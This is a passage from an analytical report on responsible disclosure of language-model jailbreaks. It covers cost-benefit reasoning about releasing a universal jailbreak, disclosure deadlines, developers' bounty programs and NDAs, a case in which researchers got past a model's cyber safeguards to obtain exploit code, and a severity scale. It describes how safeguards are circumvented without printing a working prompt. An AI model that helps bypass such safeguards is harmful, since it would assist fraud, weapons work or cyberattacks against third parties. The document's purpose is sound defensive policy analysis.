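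Without the open-weight model, releasing after three months would do no harm, so the team should go ahead. Releasing at once would also pass the test, with $100,000 of benefit against $60,000 of harm, but the net gain would be only $40,000, compared with $90,000 after a three-month delay. When more than one option passes, the team has to compare them.

With the open-weight model included, the result depends heavily on how long people keep using it. If they all moved to a newer model within eight months of the prompt's release, the harm would fall to $80,000 and the prompt would pass. It would also pass if criminals had already shared the prompt so widely that only eight of the 20 fraudsters needed the paper, which would reduce the harm to $84,000. How quickly the hosted models' developers finish makes no difference here, as long as they finish within three months.

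Now suppose that the team can share the prompt with vetted researchers after three months. This would bring $70,000 of the $90,000 benefit, with a 10% chance that the prompt leaks immediately. The expected harm is $21,000, so the team should share the prompt with them. Public release would then add only $20,000 of benefit for a further $189,000 of expected harm. Offering access on request weakens the case for full release, because most people who could put the prompt to good use already have it.

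The example so far covers only fraud, but a universal jailbreak might also help someone build a weapon. If each attacker had a 1-in-100,000 chance per month of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm from publishing the prompt after three months would rise by $42 million. Even sharing the prompt with vetted researchers would fail the test. Nobody can estimate such a probability with any confidence, yet it affects the result more than any other number in the example. Leaving the weapons examples out of the paper wouldn't help, because the same prompt works for weapons requests.

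The rule is therefore more useful to a team for finding which assumption matters than for calculating a reliable total. It also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, so questions of rights and fairness need separate answers.

### Two decisions about cryptography

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make similar decisions about attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. Their models had helped find the attacks. Anthropic published one set of results, and both companies withheld others.

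The results published on November 30 concerned lattice cryptography, a leading basis for new systems meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to the panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had expected.

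The panel found that the attack did not threaten the current US standards. Breaking them this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would fall far short. The rule's *N* is therefore zero for now, because no attacker can use the result. The benefit is considerable, because cryptographers can study the weakness before it matters and standards bodies can develop alternatives. Anthropic had applied similar reasoning in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), on two attacks that affected no systems in production.

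CIRG expects others to improve the lattice attack soon, so the risk from publishing it may rise above zero. The panel still asked AI companies to share more, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Failed attacks, for example, pass the test easily, because defenders learn what to rely on and attackers mostly learn what not to try. Jailbreak researchers could report their failures for the same reason.

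In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

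The new post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses, but every organization has to adopt them for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to move their own systems and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Others will probably take longer. *T* is therefore large, and a published method could remain useful to attackers for years. This resembles the open-weight model in the example, except that organizations can eventually replace the old cryptography, and keeping the method secret gives them time to do it.

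The secrecy has had drawbacks. The government's December 2 warning did not specify which systems were affected, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes the guesswork that followed and fears that organizations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the government's guidance that the secret might be a way to break widely used elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer.

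If that inference is right, the advice on what to replace revealed part of what the companies were withholding. Naming the affected algorithms would then do less additional harm than it seems, because capable attackers can read the advice too, and it would help organizations decide what to replace first. Soghoian's criticism is a strong argument for releasing the names but a much weaker one for releasing the methods, since most organizations don't need the methods to upgrade.

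Anthropic and OpenAI also point out that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argue that this is a reason to upgrade quickly and not to slow legitimate research. But if rivals are close to the same discoveries, secrecy will protect people for less time, and the case for withholding the methods weakens every month.

Outsiders can't tell how close those rivals are or check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. By contrast, CIRG could test Anthropic's claims about lattices itself. The government has seen the withheld findings, but it isn't a neutral judge, because the National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian wonders whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. Its call for a faster upgrade suggests that it wants them fixed, at least in the government's own systems,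 but a stakeholder analysis should still list it as both a defender and a possible attacker.

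## How coordinated disclosure works, and how model flaws differ from software flaws

Delaying publication protects people only if the developer hears about the flaw in the meantime. Coordinated disclosure is the established procedure for this in software security, and most advice for jailbreak researchers draws on it. The procedure works best when a company can reproduce a flaw, fix it and get the fix to everyone affected. With jailbreaks, each of these steps can be difficult.

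### From secrecy to deadlines

Software companies used to expect researchers to report flaws privately and wait. Some companies took so long that researchers turned to full disclosure, or publishing everything at once. They did this so that users could protect themselves and the company would have to act, but it also gave attackers the details.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University offered a compromise. It has collected reports and arranged fixes among the affected companies since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. In October 2000, the center told readers of Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would start publishing reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Luening (2000) reported in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* that some security experts expected the policy to lead to more openness. But the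 center declined to publish exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, according to Government Technology.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes the 45-day deadline. The center publishes sooner when attackers are already using a flaw, and allows more time when the repair requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It argues that if nobody offers a responsible way to publish, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force a repair.

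### The procedure for a software flaw

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK described current good practice in July 2026. In outline, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) covers these steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, through a channel that the company advertises. A good report includes a write-up, an assessment of the impact and a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
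2. The company acknowledges the report, for example within two or three business days. It should keep such reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally disclose them.
3. Security staff confirm the flaw, usually by reproducing it, and judge how serious it is.
4. Engineers write a fix and let the researcher check it. They also look for other flaws of the same class.
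5. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the embargo ends. They can adjust the date if the fix needs more testing.
6. The company publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and what customers should do. It also gives the flaw a CVE identifier, a standard reference number that lets everyone track the same flaw.
7. The advisory credits the researcher, unless they prefer to stay anonymous.

CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently. They also tell companies to avoid blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without mentioning it.

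Their guide cites ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, whose second edition appeared in 2018. Lent and colleagues cite the same standard when they describe the researcher's duty as a best-effort attempt to tell the vendor before publishing, so a researcher who tries but gets no reply has still followed the procedure.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days. It uses "coordinated disclosure" only for the older arrangement, whereas CISA and its partners also use the term for disclosure with a fixed deadline.

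The date on which Project Zero publishes the details depends on when the fix arrives, counting from the day of the report:

| Fix reaches users | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, if the vendor committed to it before the deadline | Day 120 at the latest |
| No fix by day 90, and none expected within 14 days | Day 90 |

The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. Waiting much longer would mostly keep defenders uninformed, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. Google has extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor design flaws that stayed under embargo for 216 days.

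Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that one company's fix often has to pass through another company's product before users can install it. The early notice is meant to speed up that process. A jailbreak researcher could publish the same kind of notice, which would warn businesses that depend on the model without giving attackers a method.

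### What deadlines achieve, and how soon attackers strike

Google Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within the extension. The team published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. It also found that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

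These figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because there was no comparison group and vendors may have been improving anyway. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower fixes for other researchers' reports. The count also covers only flaws marked "New" or "Fixed", which seems to exclude those a vendor refused to fix. This matters for jailbreaks because several AI developers do not accept them as security flaws.

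Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, measured how soon attackers used 495 software flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE records appeared, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The 2022 Rapid7 figure cited earlier, more than half exploited within a day, was higher partly because it covered only widely exploited flaws.

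Google's security company Mandiant reports an even shorter time. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. However, VulnCheck reports the median time from publication, while Mandiant reports the mean time from the patch, which a few flaws that attackers used long beforehand can pull below zero.

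Both measures also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. The number VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 was equal to only 1.4% of the number published. A typical software flaw is therefore unlikely to be attacked after publication, but attackers often know about the flaws they want before the public does. In those cases, an embargo mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

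It is hard to say whether the same is true of jailbreaks. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in AI products, but they affected tools such as workflow software and gateways, not the safeguards that make a model refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them. Until someone publishes those figures, a team setting an embargo on a jailbreak has to rely on figures for software flaws.

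### Deciding whether a jailbreak is a flaw

If a software flaw lets a stranger read another customer's files, the company will rarely dispute that something is broken. A jailbroken chatbot produces text that it was always able to produce, and whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer meant to block and how much the answer would help someone do harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful answers that are already available online. A researcher may need a chemist to establish that a model's answer about a nerve agent is correct and hard to find.

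*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a separate disclosure process for flaws in machine-learning models because they differ from traditional software vulnerabilities. This argument is more convincing for a biased hiring model, where people may disagree about what the model ought to do, than for jailbreaks. The developer has already decided that the model should refuse certain requests, so a method that reliably defeats the refusal exposes a failure by the developer's own standard, and it matters little whether the cause is a line of code or a pattern the model learned from data.

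### Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes

A software flaw usually behaves the same way each time someone triggers it under the same conditions. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that worked for the researcher may fail for the developer's staff. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is

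(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a jailbreak prompt works 20% of the time and the developer tries it five times, there is a 33% chance that every attempt fails and the developer wrongly rejects the report. It takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Researchers can help by reporting the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version, the settings and the date, since the developer may have changed a hosted model after the test.

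The same arithmetic makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked. If the fix cuts the jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 1%, the developer could easily run 14 tests without the jailbreak succeeding once. An attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices the attempts and blocks the account. The developer should therefore tell the researcher how far the success rate fell, not just that the jailbreak is "fixed".

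Repeated testing takes time, and staff who handle reports have less of it than they used to. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes AI-generated reports as a growing industry-wide problem and notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, a program that rewards people for finding flaws, has paused submissions. Publishing findings also takes time. Garrity found that Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings by its AI but had not updated its public list since launching it, even though over 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline.

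### Fixing one prompt or the whole class

CISA and its partners tell engineers to look for other flaws of the same class, meaning mistakes that a programmer can search for in the code. A model has no faulty line of code to find, so even if its developer blocks the reported prompt, an attacker may reword the prompt and get the same answer.

Lent and colleagues count the difficulty of fixing a trained model among the main obstacles to coordinated disclosure for language models. A weakness may be built into the model, and removing it may require retraining that costs too much. The developer can then only accept the risk or advise users on how to limit it. Their example is LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its creators took the dataset offline, but this did not change the models already trained on it. Each company that had used it had to choose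 between retraining its model and accepting the risk that the model would produce illegal images.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google went further and left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty because it doesn't consider a bounty program the right format for problems with content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, citing the defenses mentioned earlier that block a whole class of jailbreaks, but they don't say how often those defenses succeed or how many harmless requests they also block.

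The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a fix. Nobody knows how to train a model that resists every attempt to persuade it to break its rules, and Google is right that this will take long-term research. Adding a filter against one newly reported method is much easier and may protect people in the meantime.

Even if every repair were slow, that would justify a longer embargo, not a refusal to accept reports. Processor flaws can be extremely hard to repair, yet Google Project Zero applies the same 90-day policy to hardware and believes the policy has led vendors to invest more in security. Google's position is more reasonable for a single offensive answer, which a user can flag inside the product, but a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak needs a private channel to describe the method.

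Coordinated disclosure has worked for at least one serious attack on a hosted model. Lent and colleagues point to a team led by Nicholas Carlini that found a way to steal part of a commercial language model. The team told OpenAI and released its paper after the company had reduced the risk.

### When the deadline arrives

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the developer 60 to 90 days before publication. Project Zero allows an extra 30 days for users to install a software patch, but this is unnecessary for a hosted model because its users have no update to install. If the developer blocks the method within a week and the researcher confirms that the block works, there may be little reason to wait until day 60.

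Deciding whether to publish is harder when the vendor misses the deadline for a fix. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each report typically describes only one part of an attack, and anyone with the skill to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. This argument fails for most jailbreaks, because a working prompt is often the entire attack.

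Project Zero's rule for rejected reports would be even riskier. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, the team treats the report as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. A jailbreak researcher who followed this rule would release a working prompt just because the developer's bounty program didn't cover jailbreaks. CERT/CC's approach in 2000 is a better example to follow. When the deadline passes, the researcher can announce that the safeguards fail and that the developer hasn't fixed them, without releasing the prompt. This puts some pressure on the developer, though less than full publication would.

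An advisory also has a different purpose for a hosted model. In ordinary software, silent fixes are a problem because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know why it matters. Customers of a hosted model don't install updates, but a business that relied on the safeguards may want to check what its own customers did while the safeguards were failing, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) raised the question of what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. One difficulty is deciding what an identifier should refer to, since a prompt, its variants and the method behind them could each count as the flaw.

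Researchers can receive credit in an advisory even if the prompt stays private. USENIX asks authors to state whom they told and what happened, so a team that reports a jailbreak should record the dates and replies.

### One method, several developers

When several companies use the same faulty software component, its maintainer can often write one fix for all of them. But if a jailbreak works on models from five developers, each developer has to build and test its own defense. The first to finish can't describe the method publicly without exposing the other four, so the embargo has to last until the slowest developer is ready or the researcher decides to stop waiting.

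The risk of a leak grows with each organization that knows the method. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per month of leaking it. Over three months, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with one developer and 14% with five. The real figures are unknown, but CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

Coordinators and researchers disagree on whom to tell about a flaw. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable. CERT/CC's policy is probably better for jailbreaks, because a model that resists the original prompt may fail against a variant. The researcher can limit the damage from a leak by describing the method to every developer but sending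 the working prompt only to those whose models it affects.

USENIX suggests using a coordinator such as CISA when a flaw is widespread. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, the AI flaw reporting tool FLARE-AI can already pass reports to CERT/CC, which may then arrange disclosure with the affected developers. A researcher who has signed one developer's confidentiality terms may not be free to use this route.

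Disclosure also gets harder as researchers test more models. Lent and colleagues observe that reviewers in their field expect experiments on more and more models, while disclosure still depends on personal contact. A program can test 30 models overnight, but someone then has to find the right person at each company, answer questions and check the fixes. A coordinator can take over some of this work but can't automate it. Before starting, a team could reasonably decide to test models from only as many developers as it has time to warn.

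### Open-weight copies

Coordinated disclosure is supposed to end with users receiving a fix, but nobody can guarantee that for an open-weight model. Lent and colleagues still recommend a best-effort attempt to warn the model's developer. If a small group released the model with a paper, researchers can email the paper's authors or open an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face, where people share code and models. These issues are often public, so researchers should use them only to ask for a private contact.

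Sometimes researchers have no one to contact because the developer has stopped maintaining the model or no longer exists. Software researchers in this position may tell only a computer emergency response team, such as CERT/CC, or another trusted group. For an open-weight model, that group could include companies that host it for others, which can filter requests to the copies they run. These hosts resemble the companies in the middle of Willis's chain, since their customers stay exposed until the hosts act.

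The embargo should therefore depend on how long these companies need to add filters and how long the developer, if there is one, needs to prepare its next release.

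## How AI developers receive and rate reports of jailbreaks

An embargo is only useful if someone at the developer receives the report. Many AI developers give outsiders no channel for reporting a jailbreak, and some of those with a channel don't let the people who report publish afterwards. Developers also tend to decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is. In June 2026, a disagreement over one such judgment led to a new Anthropic model being taken offline for almost three weeks.

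### Which developers accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. At 96 of the companies (36%), they found no way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 8% lacked a reporting channel and about half mentioned AI flaws. The study later appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium.

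Even companies that address AI flaws often refuse reports of jailbreaks. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, eight excluded them and three accepted them. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and four excluded them. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense to a security team that mostly deals with flaws that let one user harm another, but a jailbreak gives the user what they asked for, and the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. When companies excluded AI flaws in general, they most often said that the flaw had no demonstrated security impact or that the model was behaving as expected.

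Piao and colleagues collected policies only up to August 2025, and a company may accept kinds of reports that its policy doesn't mention. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, had fixed AI flaws even though its policy didn't mention them.

A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, excluded them from their disclosure programs. These were the main options for an outside researcher in mid-2026:

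| Channel | What it accepts | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | AI safety flaws, but not jailbreaks | Open to the public; some exceptions case by case |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | By application; confidentiality agreement; up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | By application; confidentiality agreement |
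| Anthropic cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no confidentiality agreement; no payment |
| Anthropic email address | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Outside the bug bounty |
| Google feedback button | Individual harmful answers | No acknowledgment; no way to describe a method |
| SpaceXAI email address | Problems with its models | Outside the bug bounty |

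When OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety program in March, it said it would run occasional private campaigns for jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of these into a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to admit. In the earlier version for GPT-5.5, the full reward went to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. Jailbreaks for fraud or cyberattacks would not have been eligible.

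In the May 2026 terms of its ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks but asked researchers to email them with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. But Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply after emailing SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has tested models for many developers and knows people at others, but developers still disputed the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

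Developers may have a legal reason to leave reports of jailbreaks unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone suing the developer prove negligence. They don't show that any developer has ignored a report for this reason, and understaffing would explain the lack of replies equally well.

### Confidentiality after a fix

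Researchers who join the weapons-related bounty programs sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the NDA covered all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the program without Anthropic's consent, "even resolved ones". A participant may therefore be unable to publish even a general account of a jailbreak that stopped working months ago. A doctoral student who needs the result for a thesis should read the agreement before starting.

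Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it, and any weapon-making instructions it drew from the model remain dangerous afterwards. Participants in bounty programs may also see safeguards before the public does. In one of its programs, Anthropic asked researchers to attack filters it had not yet deployed.

These reasons justify keeping prompts and harmful outputs private, and sometimes the method too if variants of it still work, but not a permanent ban on saying that a model's safeguards failed and that the developer has since fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current terms protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. It is unclear whether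 someone who has signed one developer's NDA may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

Strict terms may also drive capable researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's program, but a few online comments can't show how many qualified people stayed away.

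Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty has no such ban. The company supports researchers' right to publish and says it will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. But it asks them not to disclose anything until it confirms the timing in writing, and it sets no deadline for confirming. A researcher who follows the terms could wait far longer than Project Zero's 90 days if Anthropic is slow to reply.

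### Legal risk and safe harbor

Researchers who test jailbreaks often have to break a developer's rules, because usage policies forbid attempts to get harmful outputs. The developer can close their accounts, which may be enough to end the study without a lawsuit.

The risk from computer-misuse law is harder to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The ruling and the policy both help a researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a jailbreak may not count as a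 security flaw.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer researchers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. The promise not to ban matters because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access to the model. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller reporting system, with standard report forms, programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every affected company.

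Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that don't. But the clause protects only research that the policy covers, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude jailbreaks from their scope.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models from the policy but also invites people to email it jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who do. The promise also doesn't cover the loss of an account. Anthropic could fix both problems by extending the promise to anyone who reports a jailbreak by email and adding that it won't close their account.

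### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards meant to keep the public from using those abilities in attacks.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called US officials on the night of June 11 about a report in which its researchers described getting past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Because Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, people wondered why it would do something so damaging to the company.

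Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. CNAS called the order the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

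Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials considered this a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic also showed the report to Moussouris, who largely agreed with the company. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. She thought that defenders need AI to do this kind of work and that the government had misread the paper.

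A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Two weeks after the shutdown, CNAS still considered the jailbreak's severity contested.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the method, because a test on known and planted flaws can't show whether the same prompts would help someone find a much harder one. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but it had a strong interest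 in reaching that conclusion.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding.

### When a government hears before anyone agrees on severity

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the developer reproduces a flaw and judges how serious it is before deciding what to do. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted within about a day of Amazon's call, while Anthropic needed up to two weeks to review the evidence and test a fix. If the jailbreak had given every user the full abilities of Mythos, waiting two weeks might have done more harm than the shutdown. But officials had no agreed way to find out whether it had, and the shutdown they chose cut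 off hundreds of millions of people.

CNAS proposes that the government match its response to the risk. The government could ask for a fix for the particular jailbreak, a broader correction to the safeguards, identity checks for some users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. To do this well, officials would need technical staff who could reproduce a reported jailbreak within hours.

The case also suggests that a researcher's report to a government should compare the model with weaker ones. The main question was whether Fable 5 had done anything that weaker models couldn't. Researchers can often answer this by running the same tasks on a few older models before they contact anyone. They should also state what they did not test, so that officials don't mistake a demonstration on known flaws for proof that the model will find new ones.

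Researchers may still have good reason to report to governments, because a developer may ignore a report or play it down, and officials may need to protect systems that an attacker could target. Unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, researchers should give the developer the same evidence at the same time, so that it can start on a fix while officials assess the risk.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

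After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

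| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works with one prompt or within a couple of tries |
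| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The rating starts with capability gain. A jailbreak that adds none is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. The score also falls if the model gives many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones, since the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

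Ease of weaponization concerns a different skill, the attacker's ability to use language models. Raters assume the attacker already knows the technique and judge how much more work it would take to produce a working attack. A jailbreak could give experts valuable help and still be very hard to operate.

Raters add the four scores to get an initial level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, or if an attacker could combine it with other unfixed problems. Raters need this discretion because a narrow jailbreak that its finder kept secret could score zero on two axes even if its one result was disastrous.

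Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain. A model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it, so the same behavior rates CJS-0. Researchers who report a jailbreak should say which other tools they tried and when.

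The scale measures much the same things as the earlier rule for releasing an attack. Capability gain and breadth affect how much harm each attacker can do, while ease and discoverability affect how many attackers there are. The scale has no separate score for how long an attack would keep working, so raters can account for this only at their discretion. This is a weakness for open-weight models, where a jailbreak may work for years.

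Including discoverability in the rating could also give researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks, because a jailbreak posted online scores higher than one kept secret. If developers respond faster to higher ratings, a researcher who reports confidentially may wait longer for a fix. Developers could avoid this by rating confidential reports as if the method might soon leak.

### Who decides the rating

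Researchers send their reports to Anthropic for review, and the draft does not name an outside rater. The rule against lowering the initial level limits Anthropic's discretion less than it seems to, because the company can also set the four scores that produce that level. The Fable 5 dispute depended almost entirely on capability gain. If Anthropic had scored it as zero, the rating would have been CJS-0, and officials who disagreed would have disputed that score instead of the final level. That would still have been an improvement, because both sides could have run the same tasks on other models and compared the results.

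Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to underrate jailbreaks. They want researchers to be able to appeal ratings to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the number of times it did so in its published statistics. Developers could adopt this quickly without setting up a new organization.

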